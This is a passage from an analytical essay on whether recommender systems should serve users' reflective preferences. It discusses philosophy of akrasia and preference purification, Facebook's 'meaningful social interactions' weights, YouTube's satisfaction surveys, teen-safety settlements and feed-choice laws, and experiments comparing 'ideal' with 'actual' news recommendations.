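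The difference affects what a system's designers should ask users. Martin might wish he didn't enjoy burgers because he wants his vegan colleague to admire him, or because he thinks a cow's suffering matters more than his lunch. Only the second reason is a judgement about what is good. Ruth might wish she didn't enjoy prank videos because she finds the taste embarrassing, while seeing nothing wrong with the videos. If her app's designers asked which tastes she would like to have, they might remove clips she doesn't object to. It would be better to ask what she thinks is worth her time, and why.

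Watson's account also has a gap, which he later acknowledged. People sometimes do something wholeheartedly without judging it best, and don't feel that anything has overpowered them. Ruth might spend a Friday evening laughing at clips with a friend and not regret it, even though she thinks an early night would have been wiser.

Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that accounts which look for authority inside the person also have trouble with manipulation. An app can close the gap between what Martin eats and what he endorses by changing either one. If it showed him films of contented cattle until he stopped minding about burgers, any score based on agreement between his behaviour and his values would improve. Some philosophers therefore add that autonomous people must be able to respond to good reasons and to step back from their own motives. A platform could apply a version of this by not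 counting endorsements that users would withdraw if they learned how the platform had produced them.

### The inner rational agent

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the standard that Sunstein and Thaler propose. It uses the term "preference purification" for a common procedure in economics. When people choose inconsistently, economists treat some of the choices as mistakes, work out what those people would have chosen without the mistakes, and measure their welfare by that.

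An inconsistency between choices doesn't show which choice was the mistake. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were first given an identical mug and then asked at what prices they would sell it, and their median valuation was $7.12.

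A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose each observed valuation is the sum of a true value, *V*, and a distortion, *b*, that depends on how the researchers put the question:

3.12 = *V* + *b*(choosing)

7.12 = *V* + *b*(selling)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the distortions differ by $4. But *V* could be $3.12, $7.12, $5 or something else. More answers to the same two questions would make the estimate of the $4 difference more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about *V*. Similarly, Martin's Sunday and noon answers reveal his true preference only if we assume that one of them is free of distortion.

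There may also be no *V* to find. Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent who always knows what it wants, but who is trapped inside a psychological shell prone to distraction, miscalculation and temptation. To test this picture, they imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They ask whether the display would still influence him.

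If SuperReasoner's reasons settled the matter, the placement of the food would not affect his choice. But he may have no formula for weighing health against pleasure, in which case his reasons don't determine what he should choose. He still feels inclined to take whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by doing so. If a fully rational person must have a definite preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and the cafeteria director could not learn from it what Joe wants.

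Psychology doesn't supply the missing agent either. Some economists identify it with "system 2", the slow and reflective part of the mind. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective processes evolved as a later addition to automatic ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to produce complete and consistent preferences by themselves.

A defender of reflective preferences can ask which choice best fits the person's other attitudes, without assuming an inner agent. Martin gave the same answer on four Sundays, regrets eating burgers but never curries, and pays to block beef. Choosing the burger conflicts with all of this.

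This reply works only where a person's attitudes agree. Martin's don't indicate whether he should have lentils or chickpeas. Ruth's are good evidence that she wants to stop after about twenty minutes, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether a cooking lesson should come before a comedy sketch. The order on the screen may well decide which she watches, and neither choice would be a mistake. Any ranking of all 500 candidate clips by what Ruth endorses would be mostly invented. Infante and colleagues would accept such a ranking as a useful simplification, as long as nobody claimed it corrected her errors.

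Sugden prefers a standard he calls the opportunity criterion, which avoids the problem by respecting people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. For Martin, that would favour a wide menu. It fits less well with his block on beef, because the block takes away an opportunity that he was glad to lose on Sunday but wants at noon on Monday. Even with a wide menu, someone still has to decide which dish the app lists first.

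### When the lapse is better than the judgement

Even a definite and consistent judgement can be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when men hunting for runaway slaves question him, he lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak. His lie fits the definitions of akrasia because it goes against his own judgement.

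In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. He acts for the reason that matters morally, even though his considered judgement is still the one his society taught him.

Arpaly gives a less dramatic example in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000). Emily believes she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy and eventually leaves. She thinks she has been irrational, but her unhappiness was a response to good evidence that the programme did not suit her, which she had left out when she deliberated.

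What people choose at lunch could also be better than what they endorse. Suppose Martin's cousin Owen follows an all-meat diet and considers sympathy for cattle childish. Since spending a summer on a farm, he keeps ordering the vegetarian curry and feels foolish afterwards. He might even pay to block vegetarian dishes. An app that served his reflective preference would help him eat steak, although his lapses may reflect a better understanding of animals than his principles do. The burger can also be the better choice for a customer with a history of anorexia. She might judge that she should give up one food after another, and her hunger would then be a safer guide than her resolution.

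Brown describes a real case involving feeds, although not as an example of weak will. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She came to realise that she was bisexual. If those services had shown her only what she would have asked for after careful thought, she might have taken longer to realise this.

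One reply to Arpaly is that Huck would have endorsed protecting Jim if he had thought about slavery properly, so the case counts only against the judgement he actually reached. This is plausible, but it replaces what Huck thinks with what a better-informed Huck would think. The more a system relies on such idealised judgements, the more information it needs about an imaginary person, which is what Infante and colleagues object to. Correcting people's judgements also requires deciding what counts as an error, although a system that stays close to what people say will inherit their errors.

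Arpaly's cases are a reason to keep asking whether a lapse is wise, but they don't show that lapses usually are. Most of Martin's burgers probably come from hunger and a convenient excuse. But if Owen's curries become more frequent and his regret fades, the app should ask him again what he wants. Blocks should also expire unless people renew them, so that people who have learned better don't stay bound by an old judgement.

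### Do recommenders satisfy preferences?

Researchers usually describe a recommender as a system that estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this description also serves as a moral justification. It implies that recommenders are good because they make users better off, and that users are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the justification fails as it stands, because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

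The justification has two steps, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare. For the first, researchers generally rely on behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour, such as clicks, as the "ground truth" for satisfaction. Khosrowi and Beck think this draws on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. Beck had already argued in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) that recent philosophical attempts to rehabilitate revealed preference also fail.

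Using reflective preferences fixes part of the first step but leaves the second in doubt. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, defends purification but denies that satisfying preferences is the same as being well off. People sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests. Martin's wish to eat less meat may be an example, since he enjoys burgers and would give them up mainly for the animals' sake. If the app aimed only at Martin's welfare, it might have good reason to send him the burger. Ruth's wish to sleep doesn't raise this problem, because it concerns her own welfare.

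Recommendations can also change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) call predictions "performative" when they steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Suppose the app predicts that Martin will like curry and puts it first every day, and after three months he prefers curry. If it had put burgers first, he might have ended up content with burgers. Each policy would satisfy the preferences it had helped to create, so the designers can't choose between them by asking whether he is satisfied afterwards.

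Clicks seem to carry some information about what is good for users, since almost anyone would rather have a ranked feed than a random selection from millions of clips. A defender of current recommenders could make this point without a theory of welfare, but a random feed is a very low standard. Ruth's app would easily beat it whether the app kept her for twenty minutes or an hour, so the comparison doesn't help anyone choose between those two versions. Khosrowi and Beck call for researchers from several disciplines to work out which preferences matter for welfare and whether recommenders have real information about them.

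### Brown's proposal to ask and explain

Brown has more specific proposals. A recommender that served second-order desires would almost certainly have to ask users about them. Platforms could run short surveys and adjust each person's feed to the answers, or let users choose among feeds curated by outside organisations. More ambitiously, users could tell a conversational recommender what they want to see, or an AI assistant could fetch suitable content so that they needn't open the app. Brown acknowledges that many people ignore the controls they already have, but notes that the evidence for this comes from small options such as "see fewer posts like this".

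Brown thinks being oneself requires self-understanding as well as agreement between first- and second-order desires, so asking people what they want is not enough. Some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. The lawyer might discover that she wants to paint when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Surveys can therefore help people work out what they want, but they can also influence the preferences they are meant to measure. If Ruth's app asks whether she would like fewer prank videos, the question may create the wish that the app then reports as hers.

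People can also draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from what a feed shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who regards herself as progressive but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslims, mainly because of where she lives. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed the posts would not have helped, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. Similarly, Martin might see burgers at the top of his app because the burger bar is around the corner, and conclude that he will never manage to eat less meat.

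The two proposals can conflict. If House had controlled her feeds completely, she might never have seen the recommendations that made her think. Brown suggests controls that show users how the system has grouped them and then let them choose whether to see more of the same. House could have declined, but she would still have seen how the system had grouped her.

Brown makes a good case that recommenders should ask people what they want instead of relying on watch time. Brown's case for treating the answers as authoritative is weaker, because it relies on Frankfurt's account and is therefore open to Watson's objection. The proposal would be more convincing if recommenders asked people for their reasons, as Watson's view would suggest.

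### Who bears the cost

None of these arguments depends on what happens to the cow. If Ruth decides on reflection that an hour of clips was worth the lost sleep, there is usually little to object to, because she is the one who lost it. But the cow's interest in not suffering is the same whether Martin regrets the burger, enjoys it or never thinks about it.

A system that serves reflective preferences therefore protects animals only as far as eaters care about them. In Laffan and colleagues' survey, about four in five UK meat eaters reported no intention to cut down in the following four weeks. Suppose an app has 100 customers who each eat meat five times a week, for a total of 500 meals. If 20 of them would endorse eating it once a week and the app helps them all do so, the total falls by 80 meals, or 16%. Of the remaining 420 meals, 400 belong to customers the app had no reason to influence.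 The reduction could be larger, because some people with no current intention to cut down would endorse eating less meat if they thought about it.

It could also be smaller, because some people, including many of the American shoppers in the industry survey, want to eat more meat. An app that served their considered wishes would help them do so. Even an app that helps a customer cut down can serve him well and still increase the number of animals killed for him. If he gives up beef for the sake of his heart, he may switch to chicken, and it takes a hundred or more chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

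### Whether to go beyond the user's values

One view is that a system should go no further than helping users act on their own values. Martin asked for help with his goals, but his neighbour, who loves sausages, asked only for dinner. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a right, with roots in Kant and Mill, to make choices about one's own life without arbitrary interference. People who share an app disagree about meat, and nobody elected its designers to decide for them. If one company may move burgers down the menu to protect cows, another may move them up to help cattle farmers. Limiting both to the user's own values would prevent either from using its position to campaign.

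Few people would apply that view consistently to media. A teenager might decide, on reflection, that he wants a feed full of posts mocking a classmate. His endorsement does not protect the classmate, who may never see the feed but has to live with the behaviour it encourages. Platforms remove some hostile posts under their rules, even when users want to see them. *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, a 2020 literature review by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, found that user-centred approaches to recommenders overlook the interests of everyone except the person receiving the recommendation. A ranking based only on what users endorse would have the same fault.

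The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. In *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022), Singer and Yip Fai Tse argue that people who work on AI ethics rarely consider animals, even though AI systems affect animals too. On this view, the designers of Martin's app should consider the cow's interests whatever Martin prefers.

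*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer, 2022) makes the related argument that image recognition systems, language models and recommenders learn to discount animals from data in which people already do so. For example, a food app that ranks dishes by expected orders, and whose customers mostly eat meat, learns to show meat to new customers, which helps to keep meat popular. But calling this a bias assumes that animals' interests count, and a reader who rejects that assumption will see only an accurate prediction. The Facebook audit avoided this difficulty because users said that they valued both groups of friends equally. Many meat eaters would not say that the app's ranking conflicts with their values.

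If paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, a company that puts burgers lower on the menu for the cow's sake isn't being paternalistic, because the change isn't meant to benefit the customer. Infante and colleagues similarly distinguish nudges meant to help the people they target from nudges against littering or pollution, which serve other aims. They note that debate about the second kind concerns transparency and democratic accountability. Limiting Ruth to twenty minutes against her considered wishes would be much closer to paternalism, since the company would be overruling her about her own evening.

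A company's authority to steer its customers this way is still open to serious objection. When California banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, its voters had decided the question in public, and shoppers who disagreed knew what had changed and could campaign to reverse it. A company that quietly reorders a menu gives its customers no such chance. The objection is weaker if the company acts openly, especially since a company that puts burgers first because they sell also affects animals without asking anyone. A company could list plant-based dishes first in its app, explain that it does so partly for the animals, and let customers change the order with one tap. Martin's neighbour could still order his sausages, and he would know whose interests the menu was meant to serve.

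## Time Well Spent and what platforms changed

People inside technology companies have argued since at least 2013 that products should serve users' considered wishes. That year Tristan Harris, then a designer at Google, showed his colleagues slides titled *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. Since then, several large platforms have changed the targets they use to rank content, phone makers have added tools for limiting use, and courts and parliaments have intervened. In several cases, though, the new target was still a form of engagement.

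### What Harris asked for

The psychologist Paul Marsden reproduces the slides in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. In them, Harris lists five psychological weaknesses that people have and argues that the design of many products exploits them.

| Weakness | Harris's example | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge how long something will take | A notification about a photo leads to 20 minutes on Facebook | Help users foresee the consequences |
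| Unpredictable rewards are hard to give up | Refreshing an inbox feels like playing a slot machine | Use fewer such rewards |
| People fear missing something important | They check every message in case one is urgent | Make it safe to disconnect |
| People choose differently when they pause to think | Scrolling takes no effort, so nobody pauses | Leave some friction |
| Stress makes urges harder to resist | Reading email puts the body under strain | Design for calmer states of mind |

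Harris wrote that these weaknesses make people "act against our better judgment", which is close to the definition of akrasia, but not all his examples fit it. Someone who taps on a photo without realising it will take up 20 minutes has misjudged the time, and better information might be all she needs. A person who scrolls without pausing may never form a judgement to act against. The slides also contain no measurements of how common each problem was, so they are best read as hypotheses. The Phone Dashboard experiment later supported the general idea, since most participants who could limit their own use did so.

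Harris also argued that successful products exploit these weaknesses, so a company can't stop without giving up some of its success. He called the result an arms race and concluded that only large institutions, which set the defaults for millions of people, could end it. He thought Google was well placed to do this because its main business was answering people's searches and letting them get on with their lives. But Google also owned YouTube, and one of his slides gave YouTube's related videos as an example of something that keeps people up until two or three in the morning.

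He asked for fairly modest changes: fewer interruptions, notifications that arrived in batches, and a team to set standards for design ethics. He compared friction to how Google handled unhealthy food in its offices, where staff could still have it but had to take it from jars kept slightly out of sight.

Harris left Google in 2016 to work on the non-profit campaign Time Well Spent, according to Deutsche Telekom's biography of him. In *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, Harris (2017) told an audience at Stanford that platforms such as Facebook aim to capture attention, whatever their mission statements. In 2018 the campaign became the Center for Humane Technology. That March, Fortune (2018) reported that he asked a health conference how to "make the default settings work for everybody".

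The slogan spread quickly, partly because it left open who would decide whether time was well spent. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted it as a design goal in January 2018. Each company could choose its own measure of good use, and that choice largely determined what users got.

### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube began changing what it measured before the campaign started. In the blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it used to treat a click as a strong sign that a viewer would like a video. In 2011 it learned that people often clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising thumbnails and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, yet each click would count in that video's favour.

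In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a measure, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time worked well against misleading thumbnails, because viewers who feel cheated leave within seconds, but it could not solve Ruth's problem, because she keeps watching. The blog post's author admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of, say, learning a language.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and only videos rated four or five stars count towards what YouTube calls "valued watchtime".

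Few views lead to a survey answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the missing answers. Suppose one view in 1,000 gets a rating. For that view, YouTube has the star rating as well as the information it has for every view, such as the channel, how much of the video the person watched and whether they pressed "like". The model learns which of these facts tend to go with high ratings. It might find that people who finish cooking lessons usually give them five stars, while people who finish prank compilations often give them two. It can then estimate a rating for each of the other 999 views, including Ruth's, even if she has never answered a survey.

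YouTube checks the model by keeping some of the real survey answers out of the training data and comparing them with the model's predictions. This shows whether the model can predict the answers of people who respond to surveys, but not whether those people resemble the ones who ignore them. If Ruth dismisses every survey after half past ten because she wants the next clip, her ratings will mostly cover the part of the evening she doesn't regret.

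The surveys come closer to measuring endorsement than watch time does, because a viewer can finish a video and still give it one star. But viewers rate single videos, and Ruth may like every clip and still wish she had stopped after the fifth. Valued watch time is also still an amount of time. If she watches for an hour and would give four or five stars to clips that take up 40 minutes of it, the evening produces 40 minutes of valued watch time. If she watches 20 minutes of five-star clips and goes to bed, it produces only 20. A system that maximised only valued watch time would favour the first evening, although she would prefer the second.

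YouTube now says on its help pages that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction". It still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals it uses. It also says it follows no set formula, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted rating counts against an extra ten minutes of viewing.

YouTube doesn't rank videos by satisfaction alone either. Some viewers say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend these. So it pays people to assess videos against published guidelines, trains a model on their assessments, and demotes dubious videos regardless of how satisfied their viewers are. This kind of demotion need not hurt a platform much. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

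### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interactions with friends and family over passively watching videos. He said research had found passive viewing worse for people's well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but expected that time to be more valuable.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was meant to reverse this decline.

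The measure gave points for each response to a post. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that event replies earned 5 or 30 points, depending on the type. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or word-like units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

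The formula scored kind and unkind comments the same. If a stranger wrote "You should be ashamed of yourself" under Ruth's post, the comment would add 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like from a stranger would add 0.3.

Before Facebook set the weights, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. But the company also used experiments in which it gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would then write. The weights therefore combined what people said was meaningful with what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys didn't appear to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

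It is unclear whether people spent less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019, according to which MSI had increased the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Both could be true if the first refers to the whole platform and the second to the feed, or if people would have spent even less time without the change.

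Even a clear fall in usage would not have shown that the remaining time was better spent, since people may also leave earlier because their feed has become worse. Better evidence comes from surveys that Facebook's data scientists ran in summer 2018, in which many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and politicians noticed which posts did well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's researchers found similar problems elsewhere. One analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other large publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative. Its author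 warned that Facebook should not "keep feeding users fast-food". In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from making half its posts negative to making 80% negative.

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. In spring 2020, the company stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how likely they were to attract comments and shares as they passed from user to user. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending this change to other subjects, she reported Zuckerberg's answer as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Two years earlier, he had been willing to give up some time on the platform for the sake of MSI, but now he was protecting MSI from a change intended to make the feed better.

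The best-known fix was cutting the value of the "angry" emoji. Facebook had already lowered it from 5 points to 1.5, and in the autumn of 2020 it planned to lower it to zero. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Every reaction emoji had originally earned five points, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", according to the Cato Institute, though critics sometimes describe the original weight as a reward for rage. The emoji was probably a small part of the problem compared with comments and reshares, which earned more points and could be just as hostile.

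Facebook argued in its defence that its ranking had not created the world's divisions, which in many places were growing before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, added that people will exploit any measure that a company optimises. That is a fair point, and it suggests that the safest measures are the ones that are hardest to exploit. A publisher can easily provoke comments, but would find it harder to make readers say a week later that they were glad to have seen a post.

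MSI began with a question about what people valued but became a count of what they did. Facebook also judged it by its effect on use, so a feed that people found meaningful but opened less often would have counted as a failure. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions" and recommended a different approach.

### Dashboards and time limits

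In May 2018, a few months after Facebook's announcement, Google announced tools that show people how long they spend on each app and let them set limits, and Apple followed in June. Google's tools became part of Android 9 that August. Marsden presents them as the result of five years of thinking at Google that began with Harris's slides.

A time limit is better evidence of what a person endorses than any measure in this history so far. When Ruth sets hers at 20 minutes, she states how much she wants to watch, which neither her star ratings nor her comments show. But her phone keeps the limit, and the video app goes on ranking clips by its own measure until the time runs out. Ruth can usually override the limit with a tap, so she still has to resist the same feed.

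A video app that used the limit in its ranking could put the clip from Ruth's friend first, in case she runs out of time, and avoid starting a ten-minute video in the nineteenth minute. It could also count the evening as a success if she left when she had planned to.

### Telling the feed what to show

More recently, platforms have begun to let users describe what they want. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which uses AI to list the topics it infers a user wants to see in Reels, its short-video feed. Users can edit the list or add to it. The same month, Instagram's sister app Threads began testing "Dear Algo", which started as a joke among users. A user writes a public post that begins with those words and asks for more or less of something, and their feed changes for a while. According to Leech's *How to train your algorithm*, Instagram's tool was initially available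 only in the United States, and Threads offered its feature to only some users. YouTube was testing a chatbot that takes similar requests, and Elon Musk had promised that users of X would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok.

These tools collect stated preferences, a real change from inferring everything from behaviour. Instagram's list also does some of what Brown recommended by showing people how the system has classified them. If Ruth finds "pranks" on hers, she can remove it and add "cooking".

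The design of each tool affects what people ask for. Because "Dear Algo" requests are public, Ruth might ask for long documentaries she wants her friends to think she watches, and not mention an embarrassing interest that she fully endorses. The requests are also temporary, so they suit someone avoiding spoilers for a television finale better than someone trying to change a habit. A list of topics also doesn't let users specify how much of each they want. Ruth can ask for fewer pranks, but if she removed "cooking" because she watches too much of it, she would also lose the lessons she values. Researchers have built prototypes that give users finer control.

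### Courts and settlements

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been negligent in designing their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this contributed to her depression. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors were not unanimous. They awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

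American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The companies argued that the protection still applied. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied them a new trial. Telegraph India's *US judge denies Meta, YouTube bid for new trial* reports that she wrote there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content. Meta appealed in July and YouTube said it would too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with two teenagers. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that thousands of similar cases are pending and that the next test trials should start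 in March 2027.

A settlement will probably change the platforms sooner than the verdict. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly all the American states up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Under the main terms described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a feed without personalised ranking. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge has approved the agreement.

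The settlement does not require Meta to change the algorithms behind its main feeds, according to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified against the company, compares the deal to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he says that teenagers may put down their phones at the limit and still crave more. In the Kleinberg model's terms, the settlement caps session length but does not reduce moreishness. The limit also doesn't measure endorsement, because it is the same for a teenager who wants 20 minutes and one who would endorse three hours.

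The limit may also reach few people. A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* used phone records from 1,803 young Android users to estimate its effects. According to Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?*, a two-hour limit on Meta's apps alone would have affected 7.7% of them, because those apps took up only about a fifth of their social media time. A limit covering all five platforms in the study would have affected 63.1%. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in lawsuits over social media, but Meta makes much the same argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). It says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, and it calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. This is the arms race that Harris described in 2013. The states accounted for this in the deal by making about $5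 billion of the payment depend on Meta's rivals reaching similar settlements.

### Rights to a different feed

Australia went further on 25 November 2026, when its parliament passed a law that requires platforms to let adults opt out of personalised recommendations. Under the "My Feed, My Way" rule, Ruth could choose to see posts from the accounts she follows first every time she signs in, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The government says the law will take effect in 12 months. Companies that break it face fines of up to 5% of their global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The technology industry's lobby group calls the law vague and rushed, and the conservative opposition considers it a threat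 to free speech.

Users get the personalised feed unless they object. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that when the Australian government introduced the bill in September, most experts would have preferred algorithmic feeds only for people who ask for them.

The European Union already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not personalised, and it has begun to act against addictive design itself. e-Enfance's *Meta forced to strengthen protection for teenagers in the United States* reports that in the summer of 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks from the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. Meta can contest this view before the Commission makes a ruling.

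### The platforms' case

The companies can reply that people keep coming back and that few want a feed without personalised recommendations. Only a fifth of the more than 6,000 people surveyed across six countries in 2025 would turn these recommendations off if given the choice, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that people use the app "a lot less" when the company makes the chronological feed the default. Cass Sunstein, who wants cafeterias to help people choose well, also likes recommendation algorithms. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, he says he is grateful when one recommends a book on constitutional law and shows him nothing about hockey.

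A Facebook employee made a related argument in an internal training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. If so, the company's interests would largely match its users'. But in the Kleinberg model, a platform could take away nearly all the value of Ruth's evenings before she deleted the app, and she might stay longer if all her friends were still on it.

Mosseri's observation is weaker evidence for the ranked feed than it first appears, because people may find that feed more valuable or just harder to stop using. His remark may even suggest that many people don't mind much which feed they get. If those users could return to the ranked feed with a few taps and badly missed it, most of them would presumably have done so, and use would not have fallen by so much. To find out which feed people endorse, Instagram could give each person a month of both and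 then ask them, at a quiet moment, which one they want to keep.

The survey figure has a different limitation, which is that nobody had the chance to ask for a feed that recommends well for twenty minutes and then makes it easy to stop. Ruth wants that kind of feed, but she would be counted among the four in five who would keep personalised recommendations, because she likes the cooking lessons and follows hardly anyone who makes them.

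## Building recommenders around endorsed preferences

To build a feed that shows Ruth good clips for twenty minutes and then lets her go, designers must estimate what she endorses. Some researchers ask people about a sample of items and predict their answers for the rest. Others try to infer people's values from their behaviour, or let users describe the feed they want.

### Asking people and predicting their answers

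In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders for news articles. One predicted what people "actually" wanted to read, and the other predicted what they would "ideally" want to read.

To train the recommenders, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. Participants said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also rated from 0 to 100 how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers set aside ten articles as possible recommendations and trained two models for each, one to predict each 0-to-100 rating. The models used only a person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles, so new users didn't have to give those ratings.

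The predictions were rough, off by about 25 points on average, but the article a model ranked first was among the person's true top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. Personal predictions also did better than recommending the article with the highest average rating to everyone. The advantage was 6.6 points for actual wants but only 3.2 points for ideal ones, perhaps because people's ideals are more alike than their actual wants.

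In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts. Each then received the "actual" model's top-ranked article for them, the "ideal" model's, or a random one. Both models did better than chance on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the "actual" model a paternity scandal.

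| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (1–7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

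People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but thought better of them and of the company that recommended them. But even the "ideal" articles scored slightly below the middle of the scale for making people better off, and people were only slightly more willing to use the service again.

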